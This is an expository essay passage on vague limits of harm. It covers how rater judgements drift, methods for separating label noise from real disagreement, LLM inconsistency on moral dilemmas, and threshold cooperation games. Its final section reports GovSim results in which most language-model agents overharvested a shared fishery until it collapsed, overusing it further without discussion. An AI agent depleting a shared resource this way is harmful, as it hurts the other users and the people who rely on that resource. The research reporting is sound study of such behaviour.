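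In the study whose subject is closest to harm, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Levari and colleagues had written 381 proposals and had online raters score each from 1 (definitely should not go ahead) to 7 (definitely should). One proposal they classed as ambiguous was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. At first, a third of the proposals the students saw were unethical. For one group, the share then fell to about 4 per cent, and by the end that group was rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than at the start, while the group that saw a constant mix was not.

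A proposal counted as "ambiguous" if its average score was above 4 and no higher than 6. From each class, Levari and colleagues picked the proposals whose scores varied least, so these weren't the cases that divided people most, which makes it more striking that verdicts on them moved.

Carelessness is a poor explanation of this pattern, because the shift was concentrated in the middle of the range and appeared only when the mix changed. Someone trying to find a hidden limit should, if anything, have become less willing to call a doubtful dot blue as blue dots became rare. If a dot's appearance fits both ends of the range equally well, the chance that it comes from the blue end is 50 per cent when half the dots do, but only 6 per cent when blue dots are rare. The students instead became more willing, even after being warned of the direction of the change. This suggests that they were comparing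 each dot with the others they had seen. Compared in this way, a season of 350 units looks moderate when many seasons are ruinous, but is one of the worst when hardly any are.

Such a shift can be reasonable. Levari and colleagues think a shopper should accept speckled bananas when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers may have answer to why you're never satisfied* (2018), Gilbert gave the example of an emergency room doctor, who can presumably attend to milder complaints on a quiet night. A limit on pumping is more like the law on assault, because the fish die at the same rate whether or not other seasons were worse.

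One team ran all seven studies, with 342 Harvard students in total after exclusions. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page on the website of a group that promotes reproducible research, nominates the work for replication and asks for collaborators.

The opposite shift is more worrying for a cumulative harm, because people would tolerate more as things get worse. In the fifth study, with 22 students, the share of blue dots rose from 6 to 50 per cent for one group, which became less likely to call a doubtful dot blue. If people judge harm the same way, raters who see more and more ruinous seasons will begin to accept some they used to reject. But Levari and colleagues tested this direction only with dots.

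In a slippery slope argument, someone warns that accepting one harmless thing will lead people to accept a bad one. In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) report three experiments that support the idea that such arguments work through people reappraising where a category ends. The more alike the beginning and end of a slope were, the more likely people were to put both in the same category. This gives the fear of slippery slopes some basis, but the experiments did not follow an inspector over several years to test whether each approved season makes the next one easier to approve.

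### The same question a month later

In 1978, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people whether various things belonged to categories such as fish and sports, and asked them again a month later. *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that the participants changed 12 per cent of their answers and disagreed with the majority 17 per cent of the time. A replication in 2006 found rates of 10 and 19 per cent.

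The usual explanation was that people keep the same idea of a sport but vary in how closely an activity must fit it. Someone who thinks sports are physically demanding might count hiking one month and decide the next that it isn't demanding enough. This is called degree vagueness. But a person might think of physical effort in one session and of rules and competition in the next, and then darts would become a better example than hiking. Verheyen and colleagues call this criterial vagueness and wanted to know whether it happens within one person.

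In one experiment, 60 psychology students in Leuven judged whether an item belonged to a category for 132 pairs, in two sessions about a month apart. Three of the categories were ordinary (fish, sports and tools), and three were made up for a purpose, such as "things you rescue from a burning house". Students changed 16 per cent of their answers for the ordinary categories and 19 per cent for the others. Only eight items got the same answer both times from every student, and all eight were clear members, such as goldfish and hammer.

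To separate the two kinds of vagueness, the study used a mixture model, which Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, had applied to the answers of 250 students. The model works like this:

1. It sorts people into hidden groups by their pattern of answers. If one group accepts hiking more often than darts and another does the reverse, they probably use different criteria.
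2. Within each group, every item has a position β, which is higher the better the item meets that group's criterion.
3. Every person has a cut-off θ, which is higher the more they demand.
4. The chance of a "yes" is σ(α(β − θ)), where σ is the S-shaped function used earlier for learned limits and α sets how steeply the chance rises.

A rise in θ means that a person has become stricter within the same group, whereas a change of group means that the person has changed criterion. Verheyen and colleagues entered each student's two sessions as if they came from different people and checked whether both were assigned to the same group. They found that 73 per cent of students changed groups for at least one of the six categories.

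Criterion changes were less common than that figure makes them sound. Across the six categories, students gave at least one inconsistent answer within a category in 344 cases, and they changed group in 67 of those, or about a fifth. The share is probably lower for categories in general, because the study chose ones for which earlier work had found two criteria.

The other four-fifths are harder to interpret. An item exactly at a person's cut-off has a 50 per cent chance of a "yes" each time, so two independent answers will differ half the time even if neither the criterion nor the cut-off has changed. The leftover variation could therefore come from unsettled meaning, poor knowledge of a sharp limit or slips, and the model gives no way to separate them. Some of it must come from slips. If each student pressed the wrong key once in a hundred answers, there would still be about a 70 per cent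 chance that at least one of 60 students changed their answer on a clear item.

The result matters for the river because a rater might think about dead fish in one session and about farms downstream in the next, and would then be judging two harms rather than misjudging one. The engineer can reduce this by telling raters which harm to consider, but telling them to consider only the fish doesn't settle how many dead fish are too many.

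### Whether "don't know" helps

In 2012, James Hampton and colleagues tested whether people's uncertainty about categories is like their uncertainty about facts. Someone who has to answer yes or no to a factual question they can't answer will guess, and may guess differently next time. If they can tell that they don't know, a "don't know" option should make their answers more consistent. The option did this for factual questions but not for questions about category membership.

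This is the best evidence here against treating borderline cases as ordinary ignorance, and it is to be expected if the language is unsettled, but it doesn't rule out a hidden limit. Williamson holds that knowledge needs a margin for error, and a defender of a hidden limit can say that knowing that one doesn't know needs one too. Someone who never learned the capital of Mongolia notices that nothing comes to mind, while someone deciding whether a tomato is a vegetable always has some inclination to answer. People could therefore be ignorant of a sharp boundary and still be unable to say reliably which cases their ignorance covers.

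Allowing a third answer also creates new borders. In the blue-green experiment, the point where people switched to "?" could depend on the direction of the series. Raters who are allowed to answer "don't know" about a season have to decide where doubt begins, and they may choose 290 units one day and 310 another.

### Collecting ratings along a harm series

Most participants in these experiments were students judging colours or everyday words. Calling a purple dot blue harms no one, and people who would be held responsible for a ruined river may well judge more carefully. The dots also don't accumulate, since earlier dots don't change the colour of later ones. Even the research proposals describe separate harms of different kinds, not one harm that grows in small steps. Levari and colleagues point out that ethics has no physical scale like the one for colour, so they could rank the proposals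 but not measure equal steps between them. Fish in a river are easier to count, but equal changes in the count aren't necessarily equal steps in wrongness.

The experiments are still a good reason not to show every rater the seasons in ascending order from 100 units. An ascending series might put the limit at 370 if raters switch late or at 330 if they switch early, and an engineer who used only ascending series couldn't tell which had happened. Showing some raters the seasons in ascending order and others in descending order would reveal the size of the effect, and random order would stop one direction from biasing every answer. Neither procedure finds the "real" limit, because raters in a random series still compare each season with the ones they have just seen.

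On the river where fish decline smoothly, stopping at 330 or 370 units instead of 350 lowers the season's net value by only about 0.6, from about 174.5. But if the fish collapse at 412 units, an order effect of 70 units would be disastrous. A human supervisor watching the meter during the season can't see the totals in random order, because they only go up, which is a reason to choose a stopping point beforehand.

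The mix of seasons needs as much care as the order, especially if the engineer retrains the controller on its own behaviour. Suppose the controller stops at 285 units, so that ruinous seasons disappear from the next batch of ratings. If raters respond by becoming stricter and each round lowers the limit by a hypothetical 10 per cent, it will fall to about 168 units after five rounds, although nothing about the river has changed. If other farms start overpumping and their seasons enter the batch, the limit could drift upwards instead. To guard against both, the engineer could show every group of raters the same old seasons in the same proportions, including some at 100 and 600 units. The engineer could also use the verdicts on those two extremes to spot raters who aren't paying attention.

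## Repeated-rating studies and what inconsistent answers show

Suppose 100 raters judge a season in which the pump took 350 units, and 50 of them call that total excessive. At least three explanations fit:

- Half of the raters have a sharp limit below 350 units and the other half have one above it.
- All of them share one limit close to 350, but they misjudge which side of it the season falls on.
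- The season is a borderline case for everyone, so each rater could competently give either answer.

A learned constraint with its cut-off at 50 per cent approval would stop the pump at 350 whatever explains the raters' inconsistent answers, but the engineer should respond differently to each explanation. If raters have different limits, somebody has to decide whose limit the pump should respect. If they share a limit but misjudge it, better measurements would help. If the case is borderline, no measurement will find the limit.

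One rating per person can't separate these explanations, because they can all produce the same votes, at 350 units and at every other total.

The engineer can learn more by asking the same 100 people to rate the season again a month later. If they have different sharp limits, the same 50 will call it excessive again. If they are all guessing about a shared limit at exactly 350, about 50 will change their answers. About 50 will also change their answers if everyone finds the case borderline and picks at random. Repeating the ratings can therefore reveal lasting differences between people, but it can't distinguish errors about a shared limit from borderline cases.

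Steady answers don't prove that anyone has a sharp limit, either. A rater who always overestimates how many fish died will seem to have a strict standard, and a rater who remembers last month's answer may repeat it just to be consistent.

Two rounds may also be too few to show why answers change. Suppose that 20 raters out of 100 change their answers. Perhaps 60 never waver and the other 40 answer at random, so half of the 40 change. Or perhaps everyone has a usual answer and departs from it about 11 per cent of the time, which gives the same result (2 × 0.11 × 0.89 ≈ 0.20). After four rounds, about 15 raters will have split their answers evenly in the first case, but only about 6 in the second.

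### The same kidney choice on up to ten days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in features such as years of life gained and time spent waiting. Participants judged 60 pairs a day on up to ten days over two weeks. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

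The analysis covers the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions. "Stability" is the share of a person's answers to a pair that match their more frequent choice, so it can't fall below 50 per cent.

| Repeated pair | Answers favouring the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Controversial pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
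| Controversial pair 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Answers to the second controversial pair divided almost evenly, much as in the case of the 100 raters. If everyone had tossed a coin each time, average stability would have been about 60 per cent, since 10 or 20 tosses rarely come out exactly even. It was actually 86.4 per cent, so most of the division came from people who leaned different ways and mostly kept to their leanings. One answer from each participant would not have been enough to show this.

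The leanings weren't sharp limits, though. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time for each of the six pairs, and on the controversial pairs some people gave each answer about half the time.

Carelessness doesn't explain the changes well, because the same people were almost perfectly stable on the easy pairs. They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. On the second controversial pair, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. A confirmation window appeared after each choice, and people went back to change their answer less than 2 per cent of the time.

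Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, and then scored the patients in the repeated pairs. A small difference between the two patients' scores was the best predictor of unstable answers. This is what one would expect if the pairs were borderline, but also if the person had an exact ranking of the patients and couldn't reliably tell which of two nearly equal patients ranked higher.

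Instability can also come from the analysis. When separate statistical models were fitted to each of a person's sessions, their predictions matched on 79.6 per cent of possible pairs. For a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule without lapses, the predictions matched on only 88.6 per cent, because 60 choices are too few to recover the rule exactly. More than half of the apparent drift could therefore have come from the fitting.

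*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study by much of the same team, with 404 participants who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. Those with the steadiest answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what they cared about or getting tired. A trainer should follow the change in the first case and probably ignore it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show which it was.

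Interviews can help distinguish random errors from changes of mind made for better reasons, which look the same in a table of answers. When interviewers asked for reasons in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants changed their minds about whether a feature, such as having dependents, mattered at all. Others said they needed more information and might judge differently if they had it.

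Choosing between two patients also differs from judging a total amount of harm. Two patients can be hard to rank because one has waited longer and the other would live longer, even when the choice doesn't depend on a vague word like "excessive". The kidney studies therefore show how often people reverse close moral decisions, but give only indirect evidence about how people would rate a sum of small harms.

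### Fine labels and coarse labels

Cloud in front of a mountain is much closer to a sorites series. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026) studied webcam pictures of Mount Fuji, which labellers sorted into "perfect", "clear", "cloudy", "obscured" or "bad" (unusable). In May 2025 one author labelled a reference set, and the team later compared everyone else's labels with it. In August the same author relabelled 232 of those frames and changed 54 per cent of their labels.

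Only 161 of those frames received one of the four visibility classes both times. Of these, 94 per cent moved by no more than one class, and 89 per cent stayed in the same group when "perfect" was combined with "clear" and "cloudy" with "obscured". The other 71 frames could account for more than half of the changes, so the 54 per cent figure doesn't only measure hesitation between neighbouring classes.

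The students who labelled the reference frames matched the author's exact class 49.1 per cent of the time and the coarse grouping 90.2 per cent. When the author had chosen "cloudy", 59 per cent of the students' votes were for "obscured" and 21 per cent for "cloudy". The students seem to have placed the boundary between these classes differently from the author, whose own labels had also varied. The same set of labels can contain both lasting differences between people and changes in how one person labels.

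Raters apply coarse labels more consistently partly because those labels have fewer boundaries, so fewer pictures fall near one. That consistency helps someone deciding whether a trip to see the mountain is worthwhile, but not an engineer trying to find the pump's limit. "Acceptable" and "excessive" are already coarse labels, and the engineer needs to find the boundary between them. Raters could repeat 89 per cent of their verdicts across all seasons and still answer at random when asked about 350 units.

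In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "exchange". The reader did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between the readings, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where episodes began, but only between 0.17 and 0.29 for their functions.

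The reader had devised the seven functions, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. The changes also weren't random. In two of the myths, a function that began at one point in one reading tended to begin one step earlier or later in another. This is a study of one person, but it gives some reason not to treat every changed answer as a slip. A rater might likewise notice the same turning points in a river's decline every time but vary in which one she calls "unacceptable".

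Shvets notes that researchers measure people's agreement with themselves far less often than their agreement with one another. Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues, who have studied the labelling of offensive language, recommend measuring self-agreement to separate inconsistency from real differences of opinion.

### Information, time and discussion

The engineer has to change something between the rounds to distinguish errors about a shared limit from borderline cases. If raters disagree about 350 units because they don't know how many fish died, giving them an exact count should reduce the disagreement. If they still disagree as much after seeing the count, not knowing it wasn't the problem, though they could still lack other relevant information.

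Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, test a procedure built on this idea. Their rating tool separately measures how unsure each person is about an item and how much people disagree about it. The procedure adds context to items that individuals are unsure about, and sends items that divide the group to new raters, who discuss them and write guidelines for judging them. The raters judged the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments.

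| Task | Fall in individual uncertainty after context | Fall in disagreement after guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of word pairs | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Toxicity of comments | 25.7% | 11.2% |

These figures are for the tenth of items with the most uncertainty or the most disagreement, and about three quarters or more of each remained. Adding context to every item slightly increased disagreement, by 2.06 per cent for word pairs and 3.54 per cent for comments. Perhaps some people had agreed only because they didn't know enough to see that their standards differed. If so, exact fish counts could make individual raters more confident about the river but increase disagreement among them.

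Giving raters more time might also make their answers more consistent. The kidney studies give some reason to doubt this, since people took longest over the answers that departed from their usual choice. But nobody was assigned to think for longer, so hard cases may have caused both the slowness and the changes, and extra time might still have helped. A proper test would make randomly chosen raters wait longer before answering.

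Researchers have studied discussion more directly. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had online workers classify short texts, then put them in groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. One task was to detect sarcasm. The other, which had a correct answer available, was to decide whether a text expressed a certain factual relation. Group members argued their case in writing over two rounds an hour apart, then each privately chose one of the original labels or a third option, "irresolvable".

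Discussion resolved some disagreements but not others. Success depended on how much people had disagreed at the start and why, and on how much and how well they discussed the text. A failure to agree might therefore reflect a poor discussion rather than an unsettled question.

The "irresolvable" option is close to a "borderline" option but not equivalent, because a worker could be certain that a remark was sarcastic and still think the group would never agree about it. A true "borderline" option might not help much either, since a "don't know" option did little to make people's answers about categories more consistent.

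Consistent answers can also mislead. Three raters who discuss the river might agree that losing a tenth of the fish is excessive, and then give identical answers from that point on. They may have discovered a limit that already existed, or adopted a rule because they needed one. Asking a new group that has the same facts but doesn't know the first group's rule would help distinguish these possibilities. If the new group settles on a fifth of the fish instead, the first agreement was probably a convention.

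### Removing noise from a set of ratings

Most training data contain one rating per person for each item, so statisticians have looked for ways to estimate what repeated ratings would have shown. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed a method called the disagreement deconvolution in 2021. Its central idea is the primary label, the answer that a particular person would give most often if asked the same question many times. A simplified version, with the same error rate for everyone, works like this:

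1. Estimate the probability *p* that a person departs from their primary label. Two answers from the same person differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so if 18 per cent of repeated answers differ, *p* is 10 per cent.
2. Let *s* be the share of people whose primary label is "excessive". On any one occasion, the share who answer "excessive" is *s*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*)*p*.
3. Solve for *s*. It equals the observed share minus *p*, divided by 1 − 2*p*. If 26 per cent of raters call a season excessive, *s* is (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80, or 20 per cent.
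4. Judge a trained model by how well it matches individual people's primary labels, and not by how well it matches the majority vote.

This correction is sensible when people have settled opinions and sometimes slip. It helps little with the season of 350 units. If 50 per cent of raters call that season excessive, the formula gives 50 per cent again for any *p* below one half. If the season is borderline for everyone and each rater answers at random, no rater has a primary label to recover, *p* is exactly one half, and the formula divides zero by zero.

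Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, use information about who the raters are. Suppose that some of the river's raters are farmers and others are anglers. The method works as follows:

1. Each season has one correct label for farmers and one for anglers, which may or may not be the same.
2. Each rater has a competence, the probability of giving the group's label on any occasion. Otherwise the rater "spams", a term that here covers honest mistakes as well as laziness, and answers according to a personal habit such as always choosing "acceptable".
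3. An algorithm searches for the competences and habits that best account for all the ratings, and works out the probable group labels at the same time. A rater who often departs from the rest of the group gets a low competence and has less influence.
4. The result is a separate label for each group, which a trainer can use to build one model or several.

In a simulation with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, methods that assume a single correct label got worse at recovering the minority's labels as the groups disagreed more. NUTMEG recovered most of them, even though each of the 500 items had only five ratings. Its estimates of the raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the older method it most resembles. Ivey and colleagues generated the simulated ratings using NUTMEG's assumption that every group has one correct label per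 item.

That assumption fails if anglers as a group find 350 units borderline. When three of five anglers call the season excessive, the method will tend to make "excessive" the anglers' label and treat the other two answers as spam. If this happens with many seasons, careful raters may lose influence because they disagreed about cases that really were doubtful.

Whether a rating counts as noise also depends on which answer is considered correct. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the difficulty of an item from a rater's lasting tendencies and momentary lapses, and also allow each rater a personal standard. They applied this to 500 sentence pairs that four people had labelled for whether the second sentence followed from the first. Two months later, the same people judged whether the pooled labels and written explanations, including their own,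 made sense.

When an "error" meant departing from the consensus, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the statistical model's scale) than between raters (0.30). When it meant rejecting one's own earlier label, errors varied far more between raters (1.19) than between items (0.05). The same people's work therefore seemed to show hard items under the first definition and unreliable raters under the second.

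Chew and colleagues also found that departures from the consensus were much more common on ambiguous items. This is partly a result of their method, which used the pattern of ratings to identify the ambiguous items. Under the second definition, people rejected their own labels somewhat less often on ambiguous items. At least in this dataset, people who disagreed with the majority on an ambiguous item usually stood by their labels.

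### Models as raters

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times without remembering its earlier answers, if each conversation starts afresh. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all now well behind the best available. When a model was given identical text again, its verdict changed in 4 to 13 per cent of cases.

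Another model then rewrote the dilemmas in ways meant to leave the moral conflict unchanged, and the four models gave 129,156 judgements on the rewritten versions. Small edits, such as changing the weather, reversed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, mostly within the range of the models' ordinary inconsistency. Telling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3 per cent. Changed verdicts were concentrated in morally ambiguous dilemmas, especially those in which nobody seemed to be at fault. The more a model's verdicts varied on the original text, the more likely they were to change when the text did.

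This resembles the human pattern, in which answers are stable in easy cases and unstable in hard ones. But how consistently a model answers depends partly on its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. At a temperature near zero, a model will repeat almost every verdict, even in doubtful cases. Rewording the question is therefore a better test of a model than asking it again in the same words.

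The form of the question had the largest effect on the verdicts. van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared structured prompts that asked for the explanation before the verdict or moved the instructions, and found that verdicts agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time. When they added a version without instructions, the verdict was the same in all three formats in only 35.7 per cent of cases. An engineer who used only one format might mistake the effect of that format for the model's assessment of the river.

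In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four models from three companies whether a fixed check could settle a given condition in a rule or whether it needed judgement. "Logs are kept for 24 months" needs only a check, for example, while "the disclosure is adequate" needs judgement. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with a kappa of at least 0.92, but kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on conditions taken from the EU's AI Act and American financial rules.

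Rhodes argues that real ambiguity would have made the models hesitate over the same conditions. Instead, they gave confident, opposite answers and changed many of them when the wording changed. Claude Opus reversed 33 per cent of its labels on contested conditions after a rewording, compared with 5 per cent on a control set. Rhodes concludes that the models are unreliable about where the line falls, and that their disagreement doesn't reflect appropriate caution about an unclear line.

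The argument is weaker than it looks, because the instructions forbade hedging. The models had to choose a side even on borderline conditions, just as speakers do in the forced march. GPT-4o classified 41 of the 231 legal conditions as ones a fixed check could settle. Llama classified 145 that way, including all but 2 of GPT-4o's 41. Vague cases could produce this pattern, which one would expect from two raters who rank the conditions in roughly the same order but draw the line at different places.

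Better evidence for Rhodes is that the models' order of caution reversed. GPT-4o was the most cautious model on the legal texts and the least cautious on a set of rules for a working AI agent, where it said that a fixed check could settle 71 per cent of the conditions that needed judgement. A model with a steady standard wouldn't do this. But the models were judging whether a rule can be checked mechanically, not whether a harm is excessive. Learning more about the river would require letting models answer "borderline" or give probabilities, then checking whether they were unsure about the same seasons.

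### Agreement from a shared bias

Everyone can agree on whether a season exceeded the limit and still be wrong. Rhodes found that the four models tended to make the same mistake when judging the agent's own rules. When all of them said that a fixed check would be enough, they were right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent on the legal texts, where their errors varied. These percentages are approximate because other models had supplied most of the "correct" answers. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often without making them more accurate.

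People can also agree for bad reasons. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount a project that sorted television programmes by violence. The researchers worked hard to get their labellers to agree, and ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series full of fights. Defining "excessive" river pollution only by the number of dead fish could likewise produce perfect agreement while ignoring harm to people who drink from the river.

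Scheduling can have a similar effect. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.98 for tweets all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Tweet length made almost no difference. The wider gaps came mostly in later batches, when the students may have been tired, and students working at the same time may also have talked to each other. Either way, someone who saw only the labels could easily have taken the tweets labelled close together for clear cases and those labelled far apart for borderline ones.

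So raters can agree on a wrong verdict, and they can answer inconsistently even when there is a right one. Giving them more information, more time and a chance to discuss the case can each rule out an ordinary source of error. If they still waver over 350 units after all three, the limit may be unsettled, or it may be a sharp one that people can't detect, as Williamson would say. More ratings can't decide between these explanations, because raters would give the same answers either way.

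The kind of question helps the engineer interpret disagreement. Kraus and Kroll distinguish observable features, such as how often a name appears in a document, from judgements that depend on people's beliefs and experience, such as whether a remark is sexist. Disagreement about a count is nearly always an error, but they would keep disagreement about sexism in the data because it often isn't one. A rating of the river involves both kinds of question, so the engineer should establish the fish count before taking disagreement about the verdict seriously.

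### What a trainer can do with each pattern

Soft labels can keep disagreement in the training data. If two of three raters call a season excessive, the training target is two thirds instead of a plain "yes". Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tried this with Arabic comments that three native speakers of each dialect had judged for sexism. Soft labels brought the models closer to the raters on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. Neither these models nor models that predicted each rater's answer separately could reliably identify which comments were contested.

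So the pump's engineer shouldn't rely on a trained model to signal when it has reached the borderline zone. The engineer has to find the zone from repeated human ratings and choose a stopping point outside it.

| Pattern of answers | Likeliest source | What the trainer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The same people always accept 350 units and the same others always reject it | Different standards, or lasting biases about the facts | Check that everyone has the same facts, then decide openly whose standard applies |
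| A rater changes answers even at 100 and 600 units | Carelessness or a misunderstood task | Explain the task again, and leave out the rater's answers if this continues |
| Answers settle once raters see exact fish counts | Misjudged facts | Give every rater the counts and collect the ratings again |
| Answers change when a rater thinks of drinking water instead of fish | Two different harms | Ask about each harm separately and give each its own budget |
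| A group agrees after discussion, but a new group agrees on a different limit | A convention, or pressure to agree | Treat the limit as a rule somebody chose, and ask who has the authority to choose it |
| Answers vary only between about 300 and 400 units, and still do so after counts, time and discussion | Borderline cases, or a sharp limit that nobody can detect | Keep the divided ratings, stop below the range, and justify the stopping point by the cost of going too far |
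| A model's verdict changes with the wording or format | Sensitivity to the prompt | Test several wordings, and don't count the changes as evidence about the river |
| Several models agree, but informed people don't | A bias the models share | Rely on the people, and test the models on cases with known answers |

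## Experiments with people and AI agents acting near an uncertain limit

A rater loses nothing by calling a season's pumping excessive, but a farmer who stops pumping gives up income. Economists study decisions like the farmer's with threshold games, in which everyone in a group loses money unless the members together contribute enough of their own money.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Magdeburg play such a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group's pot at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. The chips represent restraint, such as emissions that a country avoids or water that a farm leaves in the river. Every chip in the pot earned each member €0.05, but if the pot fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying chips, the students proposed a group target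 and pledged individual amounts, all nonbinding.

When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the other two, one student gave far less than they had pledged. All ten groups also reached 150 when the size of the loss was uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20. But when a computerised spinning wheel would pick a threshold between 100 and 200 after everyone had contributed, no group avoided the loss, and the average pot fell from 151 chips to 77. Groups that were uncertain about both the threshold and the loss did no better.

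Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested 500 students in five conditions to find the width of the threshold range at which cooperation breaks down. The middle column of the table shows how much one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer. When the threshold is uncertain, this value assumes the pot is already inside the range.

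| Threshold | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | Eight avoided the loss |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | One had a 7% chance, the rest none |

The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 are the same as in 2012, so the two papers may be reporting the same groups.

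### Why a wide range undermines restraint

Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine students have put in 15 chips each, or 135 in total. The tenth student can complete the pot with ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which cost €6 altogether and prevent a loss of €15. If everyone gives 15, nobody gains by giving a different amount, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Everyone giving nothing is another, since one student can't fill the pot alone. The group therefore has a coordination problem, which the pledges helped to solve. With a known threshold, 98 per cent of students gave at least what they had pledged.

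With a threshold between 100 and 200, an expensive chip lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from that, plus the usual €0.05, so each student does better by not buying it, whatever the others do. But the chip is worth €0.20 to each of the ten members, or €2 in total, so the group would be better off if everyone bought all they could, which makes this a prisoners' dilemma. Only 18 per cent of students now gave as much as they had pledged. Many bought just the ten cheap chips, and even if all ten members do that, the pot reaches only 100, where the loss is still certain.

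An expensive chip breaks even when the range is 15/0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide. The theory therefore predicts success at a width of 10 and failure at 20, and the students behaved much as predicted. Above the break-even width, where the theory predicts they would give nothing, they gave something, but not enough to help.

### Whether an uncertain threshold can stand in for a vague one

The students were uncertain about a sharp limit. They knew that the wheel would stop at an exact number and that every number in the range was equally likely. They did not have to decide whether a pot of 140 chips was "enough", and nobody could dispute the answer once the wheel had stopped. The farms on a shared river, by contrast, could still dispute whether 350 units was too much long after the season ended.

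The incentives carry over to a harm that grows smoothly. Suppose there were no wheel, and each student's loss fell linearly from €15 at 100 chips to zero at 200. Each expensive chip would then save its buyer €0.15 for certain, which is what it saved on average before. A student who cares only about average earnings would still refuse to buy it. So the game is a fair model of why many farms might overuse a river whose fish decline gradually. But it doesn't show how they would treat the word "unacceptable", which is the source of the vagueness.

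It is also weak evidence about a farmer with the only pump. The students failed because each paid the full price of a chip but received a tenth of the benefit. A single owner would receive all €2 and should buy every chip available, however uncertain the threshold. If such a farmer overpumps, it is more likely because each unit seems harmless, as it does to the self-torturer, and the threshold games don't test for that.

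### Language models sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river, use the same arithmetic.

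When the lake is full, five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they each take 11, the stock falls from 100 tons to 90, then 70, then 30, and in the fourth month there aren't enough fish left for each agent to take 11 tons. One extra ton each hardly seems greedy, just as no single fish seemed to matter in Nefsky's overfished village, but here the limit is exact and anyone who can do the arithmetic can find it.

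Most models of the time did not sustain the resource. Over 15 runs each, GPT-4o kept it going for the full year in 53 per cent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 per cent, GPT-4 Turbo in 40, Qwen-110B in 20 and GPT-4 in 7. Eight other models never did, and lasted less than two months on average. In a separate test where models chose a catch by themselves, they picked a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time, and models that did better on this test also lasted longer in the simulation. The more successful models overused the resource by 22 per cent more when the discussions were removed.

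The best-known result concerns universalisation, which means judging an action by what would happen if everybody did it. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. The agents then survived four months longer on average. But the sentence included the amount, which the simulation had calculated from the current stock, so the agents didn't have to work it out themselves. The improvement may be due as much to being given the number as to considering what would happen if everybody took too much.

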